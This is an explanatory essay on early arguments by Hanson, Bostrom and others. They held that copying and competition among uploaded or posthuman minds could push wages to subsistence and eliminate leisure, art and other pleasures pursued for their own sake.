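# Early arguments that competition among posthuman minds would eliminate pleasures pursued for their own sake

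## Evolved pleasures, copying and selection

Between the 1990s and the 2010s, a few writers argued that competition among posthuman minds could remove most of what people enjoy for its own sake. A posthuman mind, in this literature, is one that descends from human minds or replaces them. It could be a software copy of a person, an edited copy, or a mind that engineers designed from the start. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a darker one in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Kaj Sotala and Scott Alexander, who all wrote about the long-term effects of technology, later added their own versions.

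The early arguments share the same basic reasoning. People play, joke, make art and fall in love because ancestors with those tastes left more descendants. Once minds can copy themselves, or their owners can redesign them, these tastes may use more resources than they bring in, and minds without them will multiply faster. Each step relies on ideas from philosophy, evolutionary biology or economics, and a critic can dispute any step.

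### Ends and means

Philosophers distinguish what is good for its own sake, which they call intrinsically or finally good, from what is good as a means to something else, which they call instrumentally good. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that their needs ought to be met, and meeting them may be good because it gives those people pleasure. Further questions eventually lead to something that "just is" good, and its goodness explains the goodness of everything earlier in the chain of answers.

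Philosophers have long disagreed about what is worth pursuing for its own sake. Hedonists include only pleasure. Most philosophers who have written on the question add other things, and William Frankena's well-known list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Bostrom lists more everyday activities whose enjoyment arguably gives life much of its meaning, among them humor, dancing, sex, conversation, parenting and sport. The choice of list affects how bad a given future looks. A world of workers who feel wonderful and do nothing except work would trouble a strict hedonist very little, even though it would lack most of the things on Frankena's list.

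Motives divide in a similar way. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, by the economists Rayo and Robson (2012), contrasts food, which people want as an end, with money, which they want for what it buys. Something wanted as an end can also be useful, as when a person who cooks for the love of it also produces a meal. Non-instrumental pleasure therefore means enjoyment of an activity for its own sake, whatever else the activity achieves. Showing that competition removes useless activities is not enough to show that it removes enjoyment.

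### Why people want sex and sugar instead of descendants

Hardly anyone donates sperm or eggs as often as clinics allow, though that would be the best way to have as many offspring as possible. Couples in rich countries commonly have fewer children than they could support, and contraception, the standard example in this field, lets them enjoy sex without reproducing. In a passage that Econlib (2010) reprinted, the writer Robert Wright explains that natural selection gave people a love of sex and then a love of the children who followed, with no need to foresee the second love, an arrangement that worked until contraceptives arrived.

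Sexual desire is a motivational proxy, a feeling or desire that evolved because pursuing it tended to raise reproductive success. It is less obvious why evolution relied on proxies, because a creature that cared only about having descendants would still eat, knowing that it would leave none if it starved.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels answer with a small model in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). An agent must accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p; if it rejects, with probability q. It should accept whenever p is larger than q, but it sees only noisy signals of p and q, and it converts every signal into an estimate by the same rule, however reliable the signal is. Its estimate of p − q is δ. Surviving to reproduce gives the agent a utility of 1, and eating itself gives it a utility of y, so it eats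 whenever y + δ is greater than zero.

If the agent processed its signals flawlessly, the best value of y would be zero, and a creature that wanted only descendants would do strictly better than one that also liked food. If its processing is faulty, some direct liking or disliking for the act almost always helps. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that eating now would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, but the agent, which has never lived through a famine, estimates that the risk of getting the food outweighs the benefit by two points. Then δ is −0.02, and the agent won't eat unless it also likes food. A liking worth 0.03 would be enough to correct the mistake.

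Better knowledge would correct it too, but knowledge is much harder to evolve. Mutation and selection can easily strengthen or weaken an urge, but they cannot easily produce an animal born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, or how that figure varies with age and health. Rayo and Robson reach a similar result with a model in which ancestral experience has established over the long run that food is good for survival, while the individual knows where today's food is. The best utility function in their model adds a bonus for the action itself to the value of offspring, and people with this function will give up some expected offspring for more food.

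In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had, because rebuilding the whole system around reproduction would have taken far more than a few mutations. He gives curiosity the same origin. Ancestors who investigated certain kinds of puzzle left more descendants, and a planner who knew that fact would investigate the same puzzles without feeling curious. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that boredom, too, is a proxy, for exploration. Proxies also outlast their usefulness. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the same website, he points out that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to scarce calories and now leads them to ice cream.

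A human engineer could replace evolved likings with a goal and explicit knowledge, which evolution could not do. Much of the pessimism about posthuman minds starts from that thought. But the result in Samuelson and Swinkels favors the single-goal creature only if it fully understands the causal and statistical structure of its world. A posthuman mind may know a great deal and still lack that understanding, so it could do better with some built-in likings. Even then, there is no reason to expect the likings that suit a software economy to be the ones that suited hunter-gatherers, so the enjoyment of dancing and friendship may not survive.

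### Emulation

Most of the early scenarios begin with brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The usual proposal is to freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would then reconstruct the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a computer would run a model of how those parts affect one another. The result is also called an "upload" or "em". Unlike an ordinary simulation, which need only match a system's outward results, an emulation also has to reproduce the internal process behind them.

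Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it produces thought. Hanson compares it to porting software, since a programmer who knows the language of a program can move it to a new machine without understanding what the program does. An emulation would therefore keep the original person's motives, including those behind jokes and hobbies, and its makers might not know how to remove them. As long as they didn't know how, competition could change the population only by favoring some people's copies over others.

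The technology does not exist yet. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method has recorded a whole brain in any organism at the level of single neurons and single spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send). Mapping has moved faster, and researchers have reconstructed the wiring of adult fruit fly brains. The cost per reconstructed neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A new Stanford project aims to build a digital twin of the human brain and will train its model on five years of data. The Transmitter reported doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

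The ease of copying software matters most to the argument about competition. A human baby takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity and usually needs more years of training before it can do skilled work, while a copy of a trained lawyer has the lawyer's skills from the start. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, and Hanson sees no limit except how fast factories can make the hardware and who will pay for it. Copying also passes on motives far more reliably than upbringing does. Children often reject their parents' values, but a new copy starts with exactly the values of the original.

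### Malthusian equilibrium

The English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued that higher wages could not last without some control on population. More of the better-paid workers' children would survive, grow up and look for work, and wages would fall again. This process ends in a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population has grown until workers earn a subsistence wage, just enough to keep a worker alive or running, with nothing left to fund further children or copies.

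Rich countries have spent two centuries well above that point. Bostrom attributes this to slow human reproduction and a weak desire for offspring as such, which together let economies grow faster than populations. Emulation removes the delay of human reproduction, and a few people who want many copies of themselves could make up for everyone else's reluctance. If an economy's output doubled every year while its number of workers doubled every month, after twelve months there would be twice as much output for 4,096 times as many workers, or about one two-thousandth of the original amount each. In practice, copying would slow down well before then, because new copies could no longer earn the cost of their hardware. Settling other planets would not help for long, since even expansion at the speed of light adds resources more slowly than unchecked copying adds workers.

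Poverty alone does not eliminate pleasure. Prehistoric people danced and told jokes, and Hanson holds that the human taste for comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship suited maximal population growth in the conditions our ancestors faced. Minds earning a subsistence wage can therefore still enjoy themselves, provided that the enjoyment helps them earn and multiply. Competition would make a poor world joyless only if minds that enjoy less also multiplied faster under the new conditions.

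### How a small difference adds up

A hypothetical population of emulations starts with equal numbers of players, who spend a little time on games, and toilers, who spend none. As a result, the toilers' growth factor in each copying cycle is 1.01 times the players'. After t cycles, toilers outnumber players by 1.01^t to one, or about 20,959 to one after 1,000 cycles.

More generally, let p be the share of toilers at the start and r the ratio of the two growth factors. Then:

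toilers' share after t cycles = p·r^t / (p·r^t + 1 − p)

Players hold the rest. The formula uses only the ratio of the growth factors, so for a given ratio the shares are the same whether both types grow, both shrink, or one grows while the other shrinks. The table starts with 1,000 of each type, with players growing by 1% per cycle and toilers by 2.01%.

| Cycles | Players | Toilers | Players' share |
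|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,705 | 7,316 | 27% |
| 500 | about 145,000 | about 21 million | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 21 million | about 439 billion | 0.005% |

By the end there are 21,000 times as many players as at the beginning, but they make up a negligible share of the population. Bostrom distinguishes between being outcompeted by dying out and being outcompeted by shrinking to a tiny share of a growing population. He applies this distinction to scenarios of unconscious modules and workers without leisure.

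Growth of this kind cannot continue once resources run short. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the ecologist Garrett Hardin illustrates what happens then with an imaginary bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what they hold. In time the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. The process is slow, since at those rates a lead of 21,000 to one takes about 101,500 interest payments. But any difference in rates, however small, eventually has the same result, and because of the confiscations the other depositor's balance shrinks along with their share.

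Hardin's principle applies only to rivals that live in the same place and make their living in the same way, and he admits that it is nearly impossible to test by itself. When two species coexist, ecologists conclude that their ways of life must differ somehow. In experiments Hardin describes, Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions, which one varied. The arithmetic of toilers and players leaves out this kind of chance. It also assumes that the 1% gap stays constant for a thousand cycles and that nobody switches groups in that time.

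### Five questions for any scenario

The scenarios fill in these assumptions differently, and five questions help to tell them apart.

1. What makes minds differ? Selection has nothing to work on if everyone is the same. Bostrom accepts that careful checking could all but eliminate copying errors. Learning and enhancement would still produce new characters, and some people alive today would already give up their leisure to have more copies.

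2. What selects among them? It could be lenders deciding whose copies to finance, employers deciding whom to hire, or armies taking territory. A mind that repays its loans is not necessarily one that wins wars.

3. Who can edit their motives? While nobody can, competition has to make do with the range of personalities that humans already have. If owners or employers can, they may produce a worker that no human population would ever have contained. Minds that can edit themselves may also feel pressure to do it.

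4. Does enjoyment pay for itself in output? The toilers won because the example gave them the higher growth rate. If games left players better rested or more inventive, and this earned more than the lost hours cost, r would drop below 1 and the same formula would make the toilers disappear.

5. What could stop the process? Candidates include taxes on copying, secure property rights, and a singleton, which is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Any remedy also has to arrive in time. With human generations of 25 years, a thousand cycles take 25,000 years. With one cycle a day, they take less than three.

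## Hanson, 1994: copied minds competing down to subsistence

Hanson first tried out the argument on Usenet, in *Down and Out in Nanoland*, posted on New Year's Eve 1990. He predicted that once people could copy themselves cheaply, most copies would live at the edge of poverty. They would own almost no capital besides their own hardware and would spend most of their time trying to avoid bankruptcy, which would mean deletion. Investors would still pay for copies because minds are productive. Hanson thought that a thousand or a million human minds with half a billion digging machines would mine an asteroid better than one mind with a billion machines. People who refused to copy themselves could stay rich, but they would own a shrinking share of the economy. He ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

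*If Uploads Come First* added a labor market, lenders and an account of how values would change. Its argument depends on uploads arriving before engineers can write software as capable as a person. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AI to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work except enjoyment. If such AI came first and cost less to run, few employers would pay for uploaded workers, and lenders would have little reason to finance copies.

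### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which will start from scratch while she keeps her job, spouse and possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt and pay for its own hardware out of its earnings. An original who likes company will set the minimum lower, and one who dislikes competition will set it higher, but both will still have a minimum.

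In an invented example, clients spend $1 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, and 10,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. Three equally skilled uploads, Ana, Ben and Carla, enter the market. Running a copy costs $2,000 a year, and repaying the loan for its hardware costs another $1,000. Ana will make copies as long as each can earn more than $60,000. Ben's threshold is $20,000, and Carla's is $5,000.

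| Wage | Lawyers employed | Who still makes copies |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| $60,000 | about 16,700 | Ben and Carla |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | Carla |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | nobody |

Ana's refusal to copy herself for less than $60,000 does nothing to keep the wage at $60,000. By the end there are twenty times as many lawyers as before, nearly all of them copies of Carla, and the human lawyers have had to find another source of income.

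Other trades follow, including those in which no upload is trained. If the wage covers the cost of training, someone will lend a copy the money to learn the job. Hanson expected some delays because new workers learn mostly by watching colleagues, early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, and a large family of identical minds might do badly at creative work. He thought the price of hardware mattered little. When Damien Broderick suggested in 1998 that the outcome would depend on whether an upload needed a supercomputer or something the size of a grain of sand, Hanson replied that this would change the number of uploads but not the prediction of subsistence wages.

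### Whose values spread

In the example, copying stops at $5,000, although a copy could cover its running costs and its loan with $3,000. Hanson calls this a values limit because almost no capable upload thinks a copy worth making for less. A subsistence limit is lower, at the point where workers who cut their spending any further would become so much less productive that they could not afford even the reduced standard of living. Hanson accepted that copying would stop at a values limit under today's typical values, since few productive people would agree to work for bare subsistence, but he did not expect those values to remain typical.

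Carla's attitude to hardship spreads from one upload in three to almost the whole profession because only Carla keeps copying, not because anyone in the example changes their mind. If a fourth upload accepts $3,500, its copies will outnumber Carla's in the same way.

Lenders would speed this up. At a wage of $5,000, one of Carla's copies has $2,000 a year left after paying its running costs and its loan, and wants all of that money. A copy that wants only $500 can still repay its loan if the wage drops to $3,500, so it is a safer borrower. Hanson therefore expected investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values" and finance them first. Investors could interview thousands of candidates before making any copies, whereas natural selection removes unsuitable ones only after they fail.

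Lenders don't need to know why Carla accepts hardship, only that her copies will repay them. Hanson also considered cruder methods, such as drugging or even torturing a copy, then restarting from the same saved state to try something else. He did not advocate such experiments, but he thought someone would run them if they worked. He hoped that human values were varied enough to make them unnecessary, and argued that members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another, as he said identical twins do when they grow up together. This argument only weakly supports his hope, because copies who want to be different may not differ in the way lenders want.

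The scenario ends once people can substantially modify minds, and Hanson declined to guess what would happen after that. Until then, an upload's values could still drift with age or adjust to hard circumstances.

### "Frills" and leisure that pays

Hanson expected selection among uploads to favor whatever gives a family of copies the highest long-term financial return, counting money spent on new copies, new skills and leisure. He did not predict that uploads would become as poor as possible. Uploads too reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind. Those who made copies simply because they liked having them would multiply at first, then fall behind too because too many of their copies were unprofitable. Uploads would give up what Hanson called "frills", consumption that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity.

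An activity can earn back more than it costs and still be a frill, if the same money would earn more when invested in a new copy. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a lawyer's evening card games cost $300 a year in lost work, and that investing the $300 in a new copy would return $360. If the games keep her alert enough to produce an extra $500 of work, a family that gives them up will grow more slowly than one that keeps them. If they produce only an extra $320, a family that gives them up and buys copies instead will grow faster.

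Enjoyment affects this calculation only through what it costs and what it produces. An upload who jokes while she works, or who loves contract law, is no less competitive for it. Hanson also pointed out that uploads could relax in any virtual surroundings they liked if the simulations were cheap, so many pleasures would mainly take time.

Hanson expected raising children to be among the losses. Early uploaders probably couldn't create a baby's brain or simulate how a child's brain develops. Even after they learned how, they could get a fresh perspective much more cheaply from another adult than from a child. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. He also expected selection to weaken the fear of death. A copy sent on a risky venture might run out of money and be "evicted" from its hardware. Some people would call that dying, and others would compare it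 to forgetting a party after drinking too much. People who took the second view would accept more of the gambles that pay off.

Poverty alone would not make these lives joyless. Lenders would care only whether Carla repays, not whether she accepts $5,000 because she is easily pleased, feels a duty to work, or is terrified of not existing. Hanson described the winners as people who "value life even when life is hard", and being able to enjoy cheap things would be one good reason to do so. Bostrom's later scenario of workers without leisure draws on this essay but reaches a bleaker conclusion.

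### The theory behind evolved values

Hanson claimed that inherited values eventually adapt to support the largest sustainable population, citing an economic model from Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990). In the model, population size depends on resources, and natural selection acts on preferences. At equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

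Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, draws on their work for the rule that, at equilibrium, people value two goods in proportion to how much each affects fitness. If an hour of rest and two meals add equally to someone's expected number of descendants, selection favors people who would trade two meals for an hour of rest. Someone who regularly gave up three meals for that hour, or refused to give up even one, would leave fewer descendants. Selection therefore sets how much people will give up for rest rather than eliminating it, and that amount can change with the environment.

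Hansson and Stuart also conclude that selection favors people who give future generations as much weight as their own. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that such people would save at the rate that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. Rogers, who allowed for sexual reproduction, found that people should discount the future by half per generation, or about 2% a year, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Later economists disputed that figure, according to Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*. An upload's copy inherits everything, so a model without sexual reproduction suits uploads better than it suits people. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, expected such copying to produce very patient investors. That would help some pleasures survive, since a patient family can wait years for the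 benefits of rest or study.

*Consumption and fitness* (Collins, 2011) identifies two weak points in the model. It treats consumption as if it were fitness, and it assumes that nobody steals what people save. People in rich countries already consume far more than is biologically justified. The first assumption suits uploads even less, because the money they spend on comforts can't be used to make copies. Hanson's prediction about frills therefore depends on his own premise that uploads can buy reproduction directly.

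Theft would threaten uploads more than savers, because thieves could steal the workers themselves. Hanson warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. Those copies would never have consented, so the lawyer's judgment that a copy's life would be worth living would not protect them.

### What could keep wages up

Hanson wrote that "even a few such uploads" would be enough to bring wages down, and explained in a footnote that he meant enough of them to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high. In his lawyer example, if Carla's family controlled the whole market, it would do best to stay small, since 10,000 copies at $100,000 would earn the same $1 billion as 200,000 copies at $5,000 and cost $570 million a year less to run and finance. Hanson expected some families to limit their numbers for this reason, but a rival family with equally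 low demands could thwart them by undercutting their wages. His 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted by Econlib, states both conditions: enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not have organized to avoid competing.

The bioethicist James Hughes had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in 2006 he and Hanson argued about it by email. Hanson said he had been forecasting the scenario, not recommending it, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest. Hughes wanted governments to limit copying and pass laws to protect workers. Hanson answered that keeping wages far above the cost of making an upload would require preventing most uploads from existing, and that stopping the selection of values would also require a strict limit on copies of each person.

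A limit on copies per person would do more to keep wages up than Hanson's answer suggests, because a few people willing to copy themselves can push wages down only if each can make as many copies as employers will hire. If the law allowed 100 copies of anyone, Carla could fill only 100 of the 200,000 jobs. To get the wage down to $5,000, employers would need about 2,000 people willing to work for as little as she would, and if they couldn't find that many, they would have to pay more.

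The main difficulty with a minimum wage for uploads is enforcement. Hanson imagined that running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. A business with 10,000 employees would pay $1 million a year in wages, but its owner could run 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer in every country that could run uploads efficiently. Hughes agreed that enforcement would require global governance, and hoped that cheaper surveillance would make it affordable. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

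Leisure would be much easier to protect than wages. Hughes also proposed requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on unpaid activities of its own. The same work would then need about 1.43 times as much computing, so an employer who broke the rule would save 30% of the hardware cost, compared with 99% in Hanson's example. That saving would still be worth cheating for. The rule also would not protect any particular use of free time, so uploads who spent it recovering for the next shift might still earn more than those who spent it dancing.

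### Why Hanson thought almost everyone could gain

Hanson opposed banning uploads because he expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. A human lawyer who lost her salary could still grow richer without working if she owned a typical share of everything else, including the firms that lend to uploads. This would require uploads to spend a large share of their wages on loan repayments, which Hanson suggested lenders could enforce by refusing to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. People would also have to diversify their investments early enough. To help those who didn't, he preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, though he noted that if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

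Hanson did not think the copies would be worse off, because they had chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents choose children over a life of leisure. Hal Finney (2000) objected on a mailing list that individually rational decisions could add up to a result no upload wanted. Uploads might all prefer a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a million copies earning $1,000 each, and still end up with the million, because each new copy lowers everyone else's wages.

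Hanson replied the same day that economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning that buyers gain whatever sellers lose through a lower price. In Finney's example, the total wage bill is $1 billion either way, and employers get up to a thousand times as much work for it. Hanson added that some redistribution would leave every creature better off than if uploads were forbidden. But Finney was comparing more copying with less copying, not with a ban, and people might not carry out such a redistribution even if it were possible. The two also measured success differently. Hanson said in the debate with Hughes that creating a life worth living is good in itself, so the extra copies count in favor of his scenario. Someone who cares only about how well each existing upload lives has good reason to side with Finney.

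### Burning the cosmic commons

In the 1994 scenario, rich people who never copy themselves can keep their wealth because others respect their property. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson considered space colonization, where that protection might not exist. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, and whichever seed lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

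A colony builds up resources R before it launches. Each seed costs C, and it takes A launches, on average, for one seed to survive the trip. The expected number of new colonies is therefore:

G = R / (C × A)

The colonists at the front are those who advance fastest while each colony still founds at least one successor on average. Suppose one seed in a hundred survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 200 seeds will found two new colonies on average. A rival that launches earlier with 100 seeds will found only one, but it will take the next unclaimed star first. Hanson concluded that at a stable front, each colony founds exactly one successor on average, because any family that could found more could use the surplus to move faster. Spending resources on art or comfort would likewise delay a colony's launch. He compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves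 the slow-burning trunks.

The conclusion depends on many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper on fast interstellar settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, which gives selection many chances to act. Settlers who travel very long distances in a single trip would pass through few generations, and competition among them might work differently.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. Life at the colonization front would have few luxuries, but he thought the colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it. He found that a family could stay competitive for a long time even if its colonies far behind the front gave a tiny fraction of the family's resources to people who stayed put. Because invading a developed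 oasis would not be worthwhile, those people could eventually fill most of the settled region, and selection at the front would have little influence on how they lived. A strong central government could prevent the race by keeping colonists' personalities uniform, but only if it acted before the fastest colonists were beyond the reach of its threats and rewards.

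## Bostrom, 2004: unconscious modules and workers without leisure

Hanson expected competition to take away luxuries but leave workers who still valued their lives. Bostrom feared that it could take away nearly everything that gives life value and, in one of his two scenarios, leave no conscious beings. He circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May 2001 and finished it in 2004, when it appeared in the collection *Death and Anti-Death*.

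Bostrom (2002) had outlined the argument earlier in *Existential Risks*, a survey of disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Two of his categories, bangs and whimpers, are named after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is sudden extinction, while in a whimper a posthuman civilization arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of what it could have had. His main example of a whimper is evolution, and an appendix sets out the reasoning in eleven steps. He thought this kind of whimper might take a long time but still deserved early attention, because it might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

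### Past progress as evidence

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything happens for the best. People who hold this view point out that evolution has produced minds, language and reason, and that technology has since made lives longer and richer. They conclude that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will probably keep improving things.

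One of his objections is that the past success may have been luck. Suppose life on Earth-like planets produces intelligent observers either half the time or only once in a thousand times. If there are enough such planets, some observers will exist in either case, and all of them will look back on an unbroken series of successes. Humanity's own record therefore can't show which figure is right, at least without studying its details much more closely.

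His other objection, which takes up the rest of the paper, is that a trend can turn bad even if it has been almost inevitable so far. Evolution could go on producing more complex and intelligent forms of organization while eliminating everything people care about. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) similarly recommended the term "technological development" over "progress" because greater capability does not by definition make things better.

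Bostrom does not predict that either of his scenarios will happen, and he says there is no strong reason to believe or to deny that evolution would lead to them by default. He wants confident readers to become agnostic. A critic therefore can't refute him just by describing a future in which play is still adaptive, because he accepts that such futures are possible. But his remedy, a single power that controls evolution, is needed only if the bad outcome is the default, and he does not try to show that it is.

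### Minds that buy in their faculties

The "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic ability, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload who needs arithmetic only when doing the accounts can rent it by the hour. Later it can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to uploads who outsource.

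The uploads in this scenario can lose consciousness without wanting to, because each purchase makes sense by itself to an upload that wants to stay competitive. The scenario requires minds that can be taken apart, which is a much greater technical demand than Hanson made. Engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, but they can't sell its language faculty separately until they know where that faculty begins and ends.

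Bostrom considers that human-sized bundles of abilities may turn out to be the most efficient. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, and both might have to fit the executive module. He refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist because buying everything on the market has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and agreeing on terms. It might likewise be more efficient for a mind to keep its own faculties than to translate constantly between rented ones. Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to parts of other brains.

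Whether the result would be a catastrophe depends on whether anything in it is conscious. People generally assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its members, and they close one down without guilt when it no longer serves anyone. They also see nothing wrong with deleting code or surgically removing a part of the brain that causes epilepsy. If the future contained only modules and huge networks of modules, Bostrom suggests, it could be richer and more intricate than anything today and still be "an uninhabited society", which he later compared to a Disneyland without children. He thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious animal, so his objection is not to silicon itself.

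Bostrom gives no argument that the modules or their networks would lack consciousness, and says the answer may depend on what they are like. Members of SL4, a mailing list where he announced the finished essay, were already debating a related question. Jeff Medina held that a mind would gain nothing useful by losing its subjective experience, just as blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Michael Wilson replied that human subjectivity comes from poor introspection and irrational habits of thought, so a designer who had to preserve it would build a much less efficient mind. If Medina was right, competition might break minds up without eliminating consciousness. Wilson's view makes Bostrom's scenario more likely, but it depends on a theory of subjective experience that could be wrong.

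### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, which Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what people now enjoy for its own sake. Humor, art, dancing and friendship were adaptive for our ancestors, but he asks why anyone should be confident that they will remain so. He suggests that the fittest way to live in the future may be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", dull and repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

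This requires far less than the outsourcing scenario, since nobody has to dismantle a mind or edit its motives. A few people only have to be willing to give up leisure to have more copies, and the copies have to inherit that willingness. With wages near subsistence, as in Hanson's model, people who keep their hobbies can't make up the lost income from savings. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that people willing to make this trade already exist. Sebastian Hagen soon wrote on SL4 that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

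In the 2002 appendix, Bostrom says that even productive hobbies could disappear if they are less productive than the best alternative. Hanson defined frills the same way.

The loss could also begin before any hobbyist goes bankrupt, because uploads may be able to predict how competition will change the population and adapt in advance. An upload who loves painting but expects painters to lose their jobs within a year might stop painting now. If her love of painting survives, she has to suppress it for as long as the competition lasts. That seems a worse life than Hagen's, since he would have chosen to have no such desires.

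Bostrom does not say how the workers feel about their work, which makes the scenario hard to judge. Like Hanson's uploaded lawyers, they could love their work without becoming less competitive, so non-instrumental pleasure could survive in a world without dancing or jokes. Bostrom would still call that world "radically impoverished", though a strict hedonist might not.

Hagen raised a version of this objection in 2004. He did not see why humor, love, sport and the other items on Bostrom's list mattered to the value of human life. Wilson asked in reply what else there is to human life that distinguishes it from a program that proves theorems. He also pointed out that an "all-work" mind could mean one that no longer wants leisure, which is a change of goals, or one without subjective experience, which is a change in how it thinks. Bostrom's paper discusses the loss of experience in its outsourcing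 scenario, but Hagen's reason for wanting the change, better problem-solving, might lead someone from one change to the other.

The paper also gives too little support for the idea that the work would be dull. In an economy with advanced software, repetitive tasks are the easiest to hand over to simple programs without human-like minds. Conscious workers would be left with jobs that require judgment, variety or an understanding of other people, and some of those are interesting. If programs could do those jobs more cheaply too, the drudges would lose their jobs along with everyone else, and the world would look more like that of the Mindless Outsourcers. Endless drudgery by conscious minds is possible, but only if the work is monotonous and a whole mind is still the cheapest way to do it.

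### Why today's leisure may not last

To show that these scenarios are less far-fetched than they sound, Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their inherited desires no longer maximize the number of their descendants, as the use of contraception shows. He expects that if technology and society somehow stopped changing, people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control.

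Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who reject birth control and see large families as a blessing, averaged nine children per woman in the figures Bostrom cites. Bostrom (2009) later added that they have kept growing although many members leave. In a twin study of Western women that he also cites, those with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling.

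These figures support his claim that the present combination of high incomes and small families could be temporary. Uploading would end it much faster than biology or religion could. He notes that a welfare program that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt if copying were unlimited, however fast the economy grew.

The figures have little bearing on play, however. A desire for many children can spread through a population without making anyone give up music or jokes. Bostrom observes that disequilibrium can't explain such habits, because people already had them in the Pleistocene, when human desires were better suited to their surroundings. Disequilibrium explains how poverty could return, but to show that art would then disappear, Bostrom also has to show that it would no longer benefit the people who make it as it once did.

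### Could showing off preserve art and play?

Art may have served partly to impress people. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a healthy bird can grow and carry such a burden. Dancing, joking and throwing lavish parties may similarly advertise intelligence, health, wealth or powerful friends. If future minds also need to advertise qualities that others can't see directly, they might keep art and play, and perhaps even consciousness, for that purpose. Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it.

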